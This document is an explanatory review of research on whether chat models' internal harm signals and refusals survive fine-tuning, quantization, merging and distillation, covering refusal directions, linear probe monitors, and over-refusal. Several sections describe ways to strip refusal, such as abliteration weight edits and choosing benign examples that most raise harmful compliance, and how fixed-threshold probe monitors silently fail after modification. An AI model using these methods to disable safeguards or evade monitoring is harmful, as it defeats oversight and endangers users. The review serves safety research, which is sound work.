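# Do a language model's internal signals of harm survive fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation?

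## Background: refusal, internal states and the ways a released model is changed

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' messages and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. Developers test these refusals before they release a model. Many people then run a modified copy that somebody has trained further on their own data or compressed to fit on a laptop. Often nobody knows whether that copy still refuses the same requests.

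Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, declines when asked how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and the fine-tuned model began its reply with advice on planning the heist. The model still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Nothing in either dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable.

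Compression raises the same doubt. Phones and laptops usually run compressed copies about a quarter the size of the original model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that the people who make these copies usually check capability but assume without testing that refusal still works.

### Tokens, templates and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Chat models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a conversation reaches the model as one sequence, in which control tokens mark who is speaking.

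The chat template is the fixed pattern that puts those control tokens in place. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base. For example, one chat model built on Mistral-7B encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction tags, while another puts a role label before each message. Many templates end with tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. With such a template, the input ends with the user's request followed by a few formatting tokens, and researchers take most of their measurements at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

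Between the input tokens and the next-token scores lies a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as follows. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP layer, a small network that works on each token separately. Both layers read the current vector and add their result to it:

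state after a block = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. A final step turns its value at the last position into a score for each possible next token. An "internal state" here means the residual-stream vector at one token, after one layer. Because layers add to the stream, information that an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. A state midway through the model can therefore contain a good deal of information about a request that does not appear in the answer.

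### Safety training and refusal

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. They then train the base model on conversations, and the safety part of this stage usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, including harmful requests paired with refusals. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers and becomes more likely to give the preferred one.

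A small amount of such training can have a large effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful prompts from a public dataset, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. Training on only 256 examples reduced the model's rate of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 6.2% to zero.

Researchers usually test refusal by counting how often a model helps with unsafe prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), for instance, gave each model 440 unsafe prompts and recorded its harmful compliance, the percentage of prompts that received substantial help. Another language model graded the answers, as is common, because reading hundreds of them for every copy of a model would be tedious.

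What counts as a refusal depends partly on the grader's categories. Cao and colleagues had their grader sort responses into compliance, refusal, incoherent text and "deflection", meaning a lecture or a safe alternative instead of the requested help. A model can also over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A test with only harmful prompts cannot detect over-refusal.

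### Fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation

**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. Where the original layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

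y = Wx + BAx

Here A has only r rows and B only r columns, and r, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a third of the memory. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and that the product BA can afterwards be added to the original matrix to give W + BA. A downloaded copy changed this way therefore has the same shape as the original model. Even harmless training data can weaken refusal, as it did in the bank-robbery case, so the person doing the training need not intend any harm.

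**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. Released models commonly use 16 bits per weight, while a 4-bit copy allows each weight only sixteen possible values. If the weights in one small group run from −0.30 to 0.45, sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in steps of 0.05, so a weight of 0.137 is rounded to 0.15, an error of 0.013. The file must also record each group's range. In the default format that Kaya tested, 64 weights share one scale and one offset, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight; with groups of 32 it is 5. At 4.5 bits per weight, an eight-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5. Quantization involves no training, but it slightly changes nearly every weight.

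**Merging** combines several models, called parents, into one by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, each new weight is the average of the parents' corresponding weights. If a weight is 0.10 in a model tuned for programming and 0.30 in a model tuned for medicine, an equal merge sets it to 0.20. Other methods give the parents unequal shares. The parents must be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, according to *Model Merging* (2026), whose experiments drew on 27 descendants of Mistral-7B. The arithmetic works whether or not all the parents refuse harmful requests.

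**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, started from the weights of a Qwen model and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so its refusals could come partly from either. A student can also have a different architecture from its teacher, with state vectors of a different length, in which case their internal states cannot be compared directly.

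Pruning, another way to shrink a model, removes weights or whole components, usually those that seem to matter least to its output.

These changes are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models with downloadable weights. In its 2025 data, which covers image and speech models as well as language models, quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads, models with LoRA-like fine-tuning 8.8% and merged models 1.3%. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

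Released models are also often changed more than once. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM Granite model. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's release, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. The other 128 were made from other derivatives. Small models are modified even more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four base models with one to two billion parameters.

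Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the model cards, or published descriptions, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had some safety-specific field, but many of those gave only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the test or conditions behind it. Developers also rarely disclosed distillation in any standard way, so a user may be unable to find out where a model's refusals came from.

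### Probes, thresholds and AUROC

A refusal test looks at answers. To find out what a model's internal states carry, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one state vector h and returns a score:

score = w · h + b

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight from w, sums the products and adds a constant b. Fitting it means choosing w and b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on 432 requests of each kind and evaluated them on 288 others of each kind, since a probe with thousands of weights can separate the examples it was fitted on without being able to separate new ones.

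The probe flags a request when its score is above a set threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. The two rates at a fixed threshold are the probe's operating point. With a lower threshold, the probe flags more harmful requests, but usually more harmless ones too.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the probe without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

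If the probe gives four harmful requests scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and four harmless ones scores of 0.6, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.5, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones. The harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. If a change to the model then lowers every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the probe at its old threshold flags only one of the four harmful requests. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a monitor with a fixed threshold still works after the model changes.

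A high AUROC for a probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's internal states can separate harmful from harmless inputs, but not that the model uses this difference when it composes an answer.

### Two hypotheses about lost refusal

Two hypotheses could explain why a modified copy of a model refuses less than the original. Under the erasure hypothesis, the copy's internal states no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a natural guess for fine-tuning, because neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material. Under the disconnection hypothesis, the states still separate the two kinds of request, but the copy refuses less anyway. This second hypothesis assumes that recognizing harm and refusing are separable inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports that assumption, reporting that researchers can push a model's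 states in one direction and get refusals without changing whether the model judges the request harmful.

A refusal rate cannot distinguish erasure from disconnection. Two copies of a model can each comply with 40 of 100 harmful requests even if the internal states of one no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones and the states of the other still do. Testing more prompts would make the rate more precise but would not show which had happened. Cao and colleagues argue that the two conditions call for different repairs. After erasure, the model has to learn again which requests are harmful, from new examples that cover the same range of harms as the original training. After disconnection, the model still has the distinction, so the repair only has to make it lead to refusal again, which might take very little.

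Guo and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmless examples, after which the models answered most of the harmful test requests. Ten safety examples then brought the share of unsafe answers back to zero. Ten examples probably could not teach a model what is harmful across a whole benchmark, so the result suggests that the models could still recognise harm but that this recognition no longer led them to refuse. The evidence is indirect, though, because ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse almost anything that looks suspicious.

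In a further test, Guo and colleagues left the weights unchanged and made each answer begin with an apology. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. These drops are limited evidence that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" tends to continue as a refusal whatever the request was.

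The hypotheses also have different implications for monitoring. Under disconnection, a probe on the internal states could still flag a harmful request that the model goes on to answer, whereas under erasure the probe would fail along with the refusals. In intermediate cases, the separation may shrink without vanishing, or survive at one token and fade at another. The outcome may also depend on the kind of change, since rounding every weight slightly is very different from training a new student model on a teacher's answers.

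## Where harm and refusal are encoded, and how separation is measured

To tell erasure from disconnection, we need to measure how far apart a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests are. The result depends on which token and layer we take the states from, and on the direction along which we measure the distance. The most widely used direction comes from work on refusal.

### The refusal direction

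Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream. They averaged the states in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean state for harmful instructions − mean state for harmless instructions

The vector r points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and template token after the instruction gives a different r, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. The researchers tested each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on with little other change in behaviour. This vector, called the refusal direction, comes from the template's last token in most models.

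On its own, a difference between averages shows only that the groups differ. To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues changed the states while the model was running. In the first test they erased the direction. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length 1, they replaced every state h, at all layers and tokens, by

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

r̂ · h is the amount of h along r̂, so h′ has no component in that direction. The second test instead added the direction, h′ = h + r, at all tokens of the layer r came from.

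Both tests, erasing the refusal direction and adding it, were run on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction erased, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a fake exposé of a president's heroin habit that it had previously refused to write. With the direction added, models refused ordinary instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

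The erasure can also be permanent. Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it no longer writes anything along r̂. Others have since published models edited this way, known as abliterated models, for the major open model families. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B's compliance reached 79.9% without its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and only 22.6% with it. The researchers could not fully explain this gap, but it suggests that removing one direction doesn't always remove all of a model's refusal.

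Their tests establish what the direction does, but they acknowledge that, despite its name, it might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple description. A direction that represented "this request is dangerous" would also pass both tests if the model refuses dangerous requests.

### A separate harmfulness direction

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to separate a model's internal signals of harm and refusal. They had noticed that a chat model may stop refusing a request if the template tokens after it are deleted. The model has already processed the whole request by the request's last token, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen during these few template tokens.

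A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its mistakes are the most useful cases for distinguishing a signal of harm from a signal of refusal. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal states on these mistakes with two clusters of states, one for harmful requests that it refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the request's last token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the template's last token. Harmless requests that the model refused also grouped by content at the first position and by the model's response at the second.

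The harmfulness direction is also a difference of means, but taken at the request's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes models refuse it, so refusals alone cannot show that the two differ. Zhao and colleagues tested for a difference with a "reply inversion task". They described a request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so that it had to use a word of agreement to report harm. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

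The first of these results is stronger, because a direction that merely triggered refusals should not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, because "No" can itself be a refusal. When the request was about making a bomb and the normal answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction seems to push towards "No" whatever the request is. This is good evidence that it isn't a harm signal, but it also means that the unchanged answer about the cake cannot show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same.

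Zhao and colleagues then deliberately fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but their internal states at the last token of harmful requests still fell on the harmful side. This supports disconnection more directly than the repair experiments of Guo and colleagues. According to the project page, the refusal signal also barely changed. The conference abstract doesn't include this claim, which would be hard to reconcile with the models no longer refusing.

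Cao and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two positions in unmodified models. They fitted a probe at each position and tested it on harmful requests from new sources and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that were written to look harmful and that chat models tend to refuse. At the template's last token, the probe flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of the harmless ones. At the request's last token, it flagged only 1–6% of the harmless ones, so it was much less prone to the models' own over-refusal. But it also flagged only 27–51% of the harmful requests, so it would perform poorly if used as it stands.

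A later paper, *HARC* (2026), again finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal and follows them into the tokens of the answer. To defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), it fine-tunes the model to couple the two directions.

### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It describes a search for cones of vectors that all control refusal. Each cone consists of the mixtures of a few perpendicular vectors in any non-negative proportions, and every mixture strengthens refusal. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. On this account, the direction that Arditi and colleagues extracted is enough to control refusal, but other directions can control it too.

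*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds and computes a direction for each. The cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs are close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features shared by all the kinds, with additional features specific to each kind that shape the style of the refusal.

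These results are compatible with the 2024 experiments, which needed only one effective direction per model. But they matter for measuring a modified copy, because if refusal has several components, the copy could lose separation along the original direction and still refuse through another component. It could also keep that separation but start answering one category of request it used to refuse.

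The harm direction a probe finds also depends on how it is extracted. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) extracted harm directions from four small instruction-tuned models in two ways. One used the state at the template's last token, and the other used the largest value each entry of the state vector reached across the request's tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart. Erasing the first and refitting the second changed AUROC by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of reading the states, not a unique harm feature. A claim that the harm direction survived is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the layer, the token and the extraction method.

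### Harm or wording

A more damaging objection is that these directions may have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that separated harmful benchmarks from ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests with the same grammar and length but harmless content, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for harm should have classified these rewrites as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites in another style, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly.

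Individual words also caused the probes to make errors. The XSTest benchmark includes safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of those prompts as harmful.

If every request phrased in a certain way is harmful in the fitting data, a probe can learn the phrasing instead of the content, because both predict the label equally well. The problem lies in the probes and their data rather than in the models, which were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts from four of the datasets were harmful.

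The objection is serious, though, when the question is whether harm signals survive modification. A probe that relies on phrasing could separate two datasets equally well before and after fine-tuning. This would show only that the modified model can still distinguish a curt command from a chatty question, which any working language model can do even if its safety training has been lost.

### Decodable information and information in use

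Even a probe that tracked harm perfectly would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, Cao and colleagues used the state at the template's last token to predict whether a request was longer than the median for its class, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but chat models presumably don't refuse harmful requests because of their length.

Abliteration removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests were as detectable in abliterated models as in the instruction-tuned models they came from, to within 0.003 AUROC. A probe can therefore score close to 1 on a model that hardly refuses anything.

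Showing that a model uses a signal requires changing its internal state and observing whether its answer changes. However, a large intervention along a direction can put the model into states that never arise in normal operation, and a large enough one degrades its output.

### The measures

The simplest measure of where a request lies is its projection on a direction:

s = r̂ · h

A linear probe's score is the same kind of quantity, with learned weights in place of r̂. The gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests is tempting as a measure of separation, but it depends on scale. A modification that doubled every state vector would double the gap without making the two groups any easier to tell apart. Dividing by the spread of the scores removes this problem:

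d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s_p

Here m₁ is the mean score of the harmful requests, m₀ that of the harmless ones, and s_p the pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size, s_p is the square root of the average of the two variances. Retention compares the two models:

retention = d′ in the modified model / d′ in the original

Like AUROC, d′ stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, even if the shift makes a fixed threshold useless. d′ alone also doesn't show whether a group of requests moved together or a few of them moved far and widened the spread.

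Retention also doesn't show how large d′ was to begin with. For normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Retention is 0.5 whether d′ falls from 8 to 4 or from 2 to 1, but the first fall leaves AUROC at 0.998, while the second lowers it from 0.92 to 0.76.

AUROC hardly changes once two groups are well separated, so it can hide differences between methods. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods of fitting a direction, with mean AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, the first method caught 79.7% of harmful requests and the second caught 70.6%.

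One can also compare the directions themselves, by computing a difference of means in each model and taking the cosine:

cosine = (r_old · r_new) / (|r_old| |r_new|)

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. But a direction can turn without any loss of separation. Llorente-Saguer compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in four families. In three of them, the harm direction turned by 17° to 39°, and the base model's direction still worked in the tuned model almost as well as the tuned model's own. In Gemma-3 it turned by 73°, a cosine of about 0.29. The old direction's AUROC there was 0.922, and at 1% false positives it caught 17.5% of harmful requests, against 75.1% for a newly fitted direction. The tuned model still separated harmful requests, but along a different direction.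 The cosine can also miss a loss of separation, because it ignores length and stays at 1 even if the gap along an unchanged direction shrinks to almost nothing.

The Gemma-3 case shows why researchers distinguish frozen probes from refit probes. They set a frozen probe's weights, constant and any input rescaling on the original model, then apply the probe unchanged to the modified one. If the frozen probe fails, the information may be gone or may only have moved. A refit probe, fitted on the modified model's own states, can partly distinguish these cases. If it succeeds where the frozen probe failed, the information has moved. If both fail, no linear probe of that kind works any more, though a nonlinear one still might.

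Refitting a probe on the changed model hides the failure of a monitor still using the original probe, and the new probe may succeed by relying on a different signal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) includes an intermediate test that keeps the original probe's weights but sets a new threshold using only harmless prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests are each normally distributed with the same spread, and the threshold is 4, halfway between the original means. After a modification, the harmful requests score lower and the scores in both groups spread out.

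| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless requests | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score, harmful requests | 8 | 4.24 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 1 | 1.3 |
| d′ | 8 | 3.26 |
| AUROC | almost exactly 1 | 0.989 |
| Harmful requests missed at threshold 4 | 0.003% | 43% |
| Harmless requests flagged at threshold 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The numbers are idealised, but they use the median changes that Cao and colleagues measured at the template's last token in fine-tuned models whose refusal had weakened. The gap shrinks to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grows by a factor of 1.30.

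Retention is 3.26/8, or 0.41, so most of the separation is lost, although the AUROC of 0.989 suggests hardly any loss. Neither figure gives the miss rate, which someone running the monitor would want. The monitor now misses 43% of harmful requests because their mean score has dropped to just above the threshold. Moving the threshold to 2.12, halfway between the new means, would reduce the misses to about 5% but would also flag about 5% of harmless requests. If the direction had not turned, the cosine would be 1 and would not show the problem.

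### Controls

Any of these measures will usually give excellent results on a badly chosen pair of datasets. AdvBench is a common source of harmful requests. In the version that Llorente-Saguer used, every prompt ended in a full stop or similar mark, compared with 0.1% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca. A classifier using only final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. This matters most for readings at the request's last token, which may well be the full stop.

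A probe could also separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their length. Cao and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts. Their probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on these pairs in the original models, which rules out length as the explanation, but not vocabulary or tone.

To test whether vocabulary alone could explain a probe's accuracy, researchers can compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, an old statistical method, on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%. Where word counts work as well as a probe, results on that test set cannot show that the model's states carry any information beyond the words.

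Requests from sources outside a probe's training data are a harder test, and the published results on them seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues fitted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states for Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out items from those two sources but detected 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, ranked HarmBench requests above Alpaca ones with an AUROC of 0.961.

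The disagreement comes partly from what they measured. The 7.5% is a detection rate at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Cao and colleagues' probes show both effects. The probes that flagged only 27–51% of unseen harmful requests at the request's last token belong to a set with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary unseen requests. The fitting data probably matter as well, and near-perfect separation on familiar sources partly reflects the sources themselves. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so a probe could do well by treating commands as harmless, and would then miss the requests in a benchmark of harmful commands. The AUROC of Cao and colleagues' probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.93 against the deliberately suspicious-looking requests of OR-Bench-Hard.

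Before-and-after comparisons need a different control. Fine-tuning changes a model's states in general, so a weaker harm reading might only reflect that broader change. Cao and colleagues therefore froze a second probe, for the request-length property described above, and applied it to the same modified models. They defined "long" separately within the harmful and harmless groups, so the label is uninformative about harm. If the length reading deteriorates as much as the harm reading, there is no reason to think that the modification affected the harm signal specifically.

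The remaining control is a base model, which has had no safety training. Llorente-Saguer found that, with the better of the two fitting methods, AUROC differed by at most 0.013 between the base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions within each family. When Wang and colleagues tested probes on unseen harmful requests, accuracy was similarly low for base models (33–47%) and instruction-tuned models (34–43%). Much of the signal that probes detect as harm therefore seems to come from pretraining, as knowledge of the subject or familiarity with the wording. If a modified chat model separates harmful from harmless requests only as well as its base model does, that separation is no evidence that any of its safety training has survived.

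## Why harmless training data can weaken refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, another public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 330 requests, now known as HEx-PHI, that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

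| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A deliberate attack using 100 openly harmful examples did far more damage, raising Llama-2's harmfulness rate to 80.0%. A company can screen its data for such examples, but Alpaca contains almost none.

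Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, though they didn't test either directly. The model might forget its safety training while it learns something new, or training it to be helpful might make it less harmless, since the two goals already conflict. The researchers found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse, while extra passes through the data did not reliably add to it.

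Harmless datasets of the same size can weaken refusal by different amounts, so forgetting doesn't depend only on the amount of new training.

### Which examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for the examples that weaken refusal most. Their main method uses gradients. The gradient g(z) gives the direction in weight space along which the model's loss on an example z rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way. The effect on the loss for some other example z′ is roughly

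drop in loss on z′ ≈ η g(z) · g(z′)

Suppose z′ is a request for bomb-making instructions together with a helpful answer. If the product is positive, training on z makes that answer more likely, even if z is about holiday packing. He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten harmful requests with harmful answers (g_harm) and of the same requests with safe answers (g_safe), and ranked each harmless example by

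score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

A cheaper method ranked examples by how closely the model's internal state at the end of the answer resembled its state on harmful examples.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 13.0% of 520 harmful AdvBench requests after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. Compliance was 66.5% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples ranked highest by gradient, and 71.0% after fine-tuning on the 100 ranked highest by internal state. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca gave 34.6%, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%.

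Many of the selected examples turned out to be lists or arithmetic. To test whether format mattered, He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front. Harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is some of the clearest evidence on harmless data, because the subject matter stayed the same. A likely explanation is that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its answer, so a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with "I'm sorry".

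Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found harmless examples that weaken refusal without comparing them to harmful ones. They picked outliers by the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, g(z) · g(z), which is large when training on the example would move the weights a lot. Over 90% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had very short answers. Training on these examples weakened refusal but also made the model terse. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers replied only "Cocaine."

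Guan and colleagues therefore added a term that favours longer answers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen this way, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harm score of 3.47 out of 5 on HEx-PHI, compared with 1.13 for random examples and 3.55 for openly harmful ones. The same examples also weakened refusal in other model families. Short answers also fit the first-token explanation, because a one-word answer trains the model only on its first tokens.

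### Instructions and tasks

Some harmless datasets hardly affect refusal. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on seven datasets whose questions have definite right answers, such as multiple-choice tests and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Harmful compliance on AdvBench stayed at 0% after all seven. They contrast this with the 2023 rates of 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly, but those rates come from a different set of requests and a different judge.

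Cao and colleagues compared datasets more fairly, using one training recipe and one set of requests for seven chat models. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. Dolly did so in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical questions, mostly changed it by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

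The form of the data seems to matter more than its subject. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. After training on the usual format, in which the model chooses between two options, it complied with 0.2% of harmful requests. After training on the same items rewritten by another language model as instructions with full answers, it complied with 29.4%. The rewritten items may teach a model to carry out whatever an instruction asks, whereas choosing between options teaches it little about instructions.

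But task data are not reliably safe. He et al. fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on 100 random GSM8K examples and measured 41.0% harmful compliance, whereas Eiras et al. found the same model unaffected by the full dataset of 7,473 examples. He et al. made five passes over their data, Eiras et al. made one, and the two groups used different judges. Either difference could have affected the results. Chance also matters, because changing only the random seed moved harmful compliance by up to 26 points in Cao et al.'s runs.

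### Does the choice of examples matter?

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on almost any harmless examples can weaken refusal. They fully fine-tuned the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions with extra safety training on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, and repeated the experiment with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 5,000 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
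|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Under full fine-tuning, 100 examples did about as much damage as 5,000, which is hard to explain as gradual forgetting. LoRA largely protected the released model at 100 examples but not at 5,000.

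To test whether damaging examples are necessary, Guo and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca by the two earlier methods and trained on the bottom 100. If conflict between an example's gradient and safety causes the damage, these examples should be nearly safe. With a ranking based on the work of He and colleagues, 52.7% to 54.6% of answers were still unsafe across the three starting models, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on random examples. With the outlier ranking of Guan and colleagues, 61.8% to 70.6% were unsafe, and the bottom 100 damaged the model with the most safety training more than random examples did. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it.

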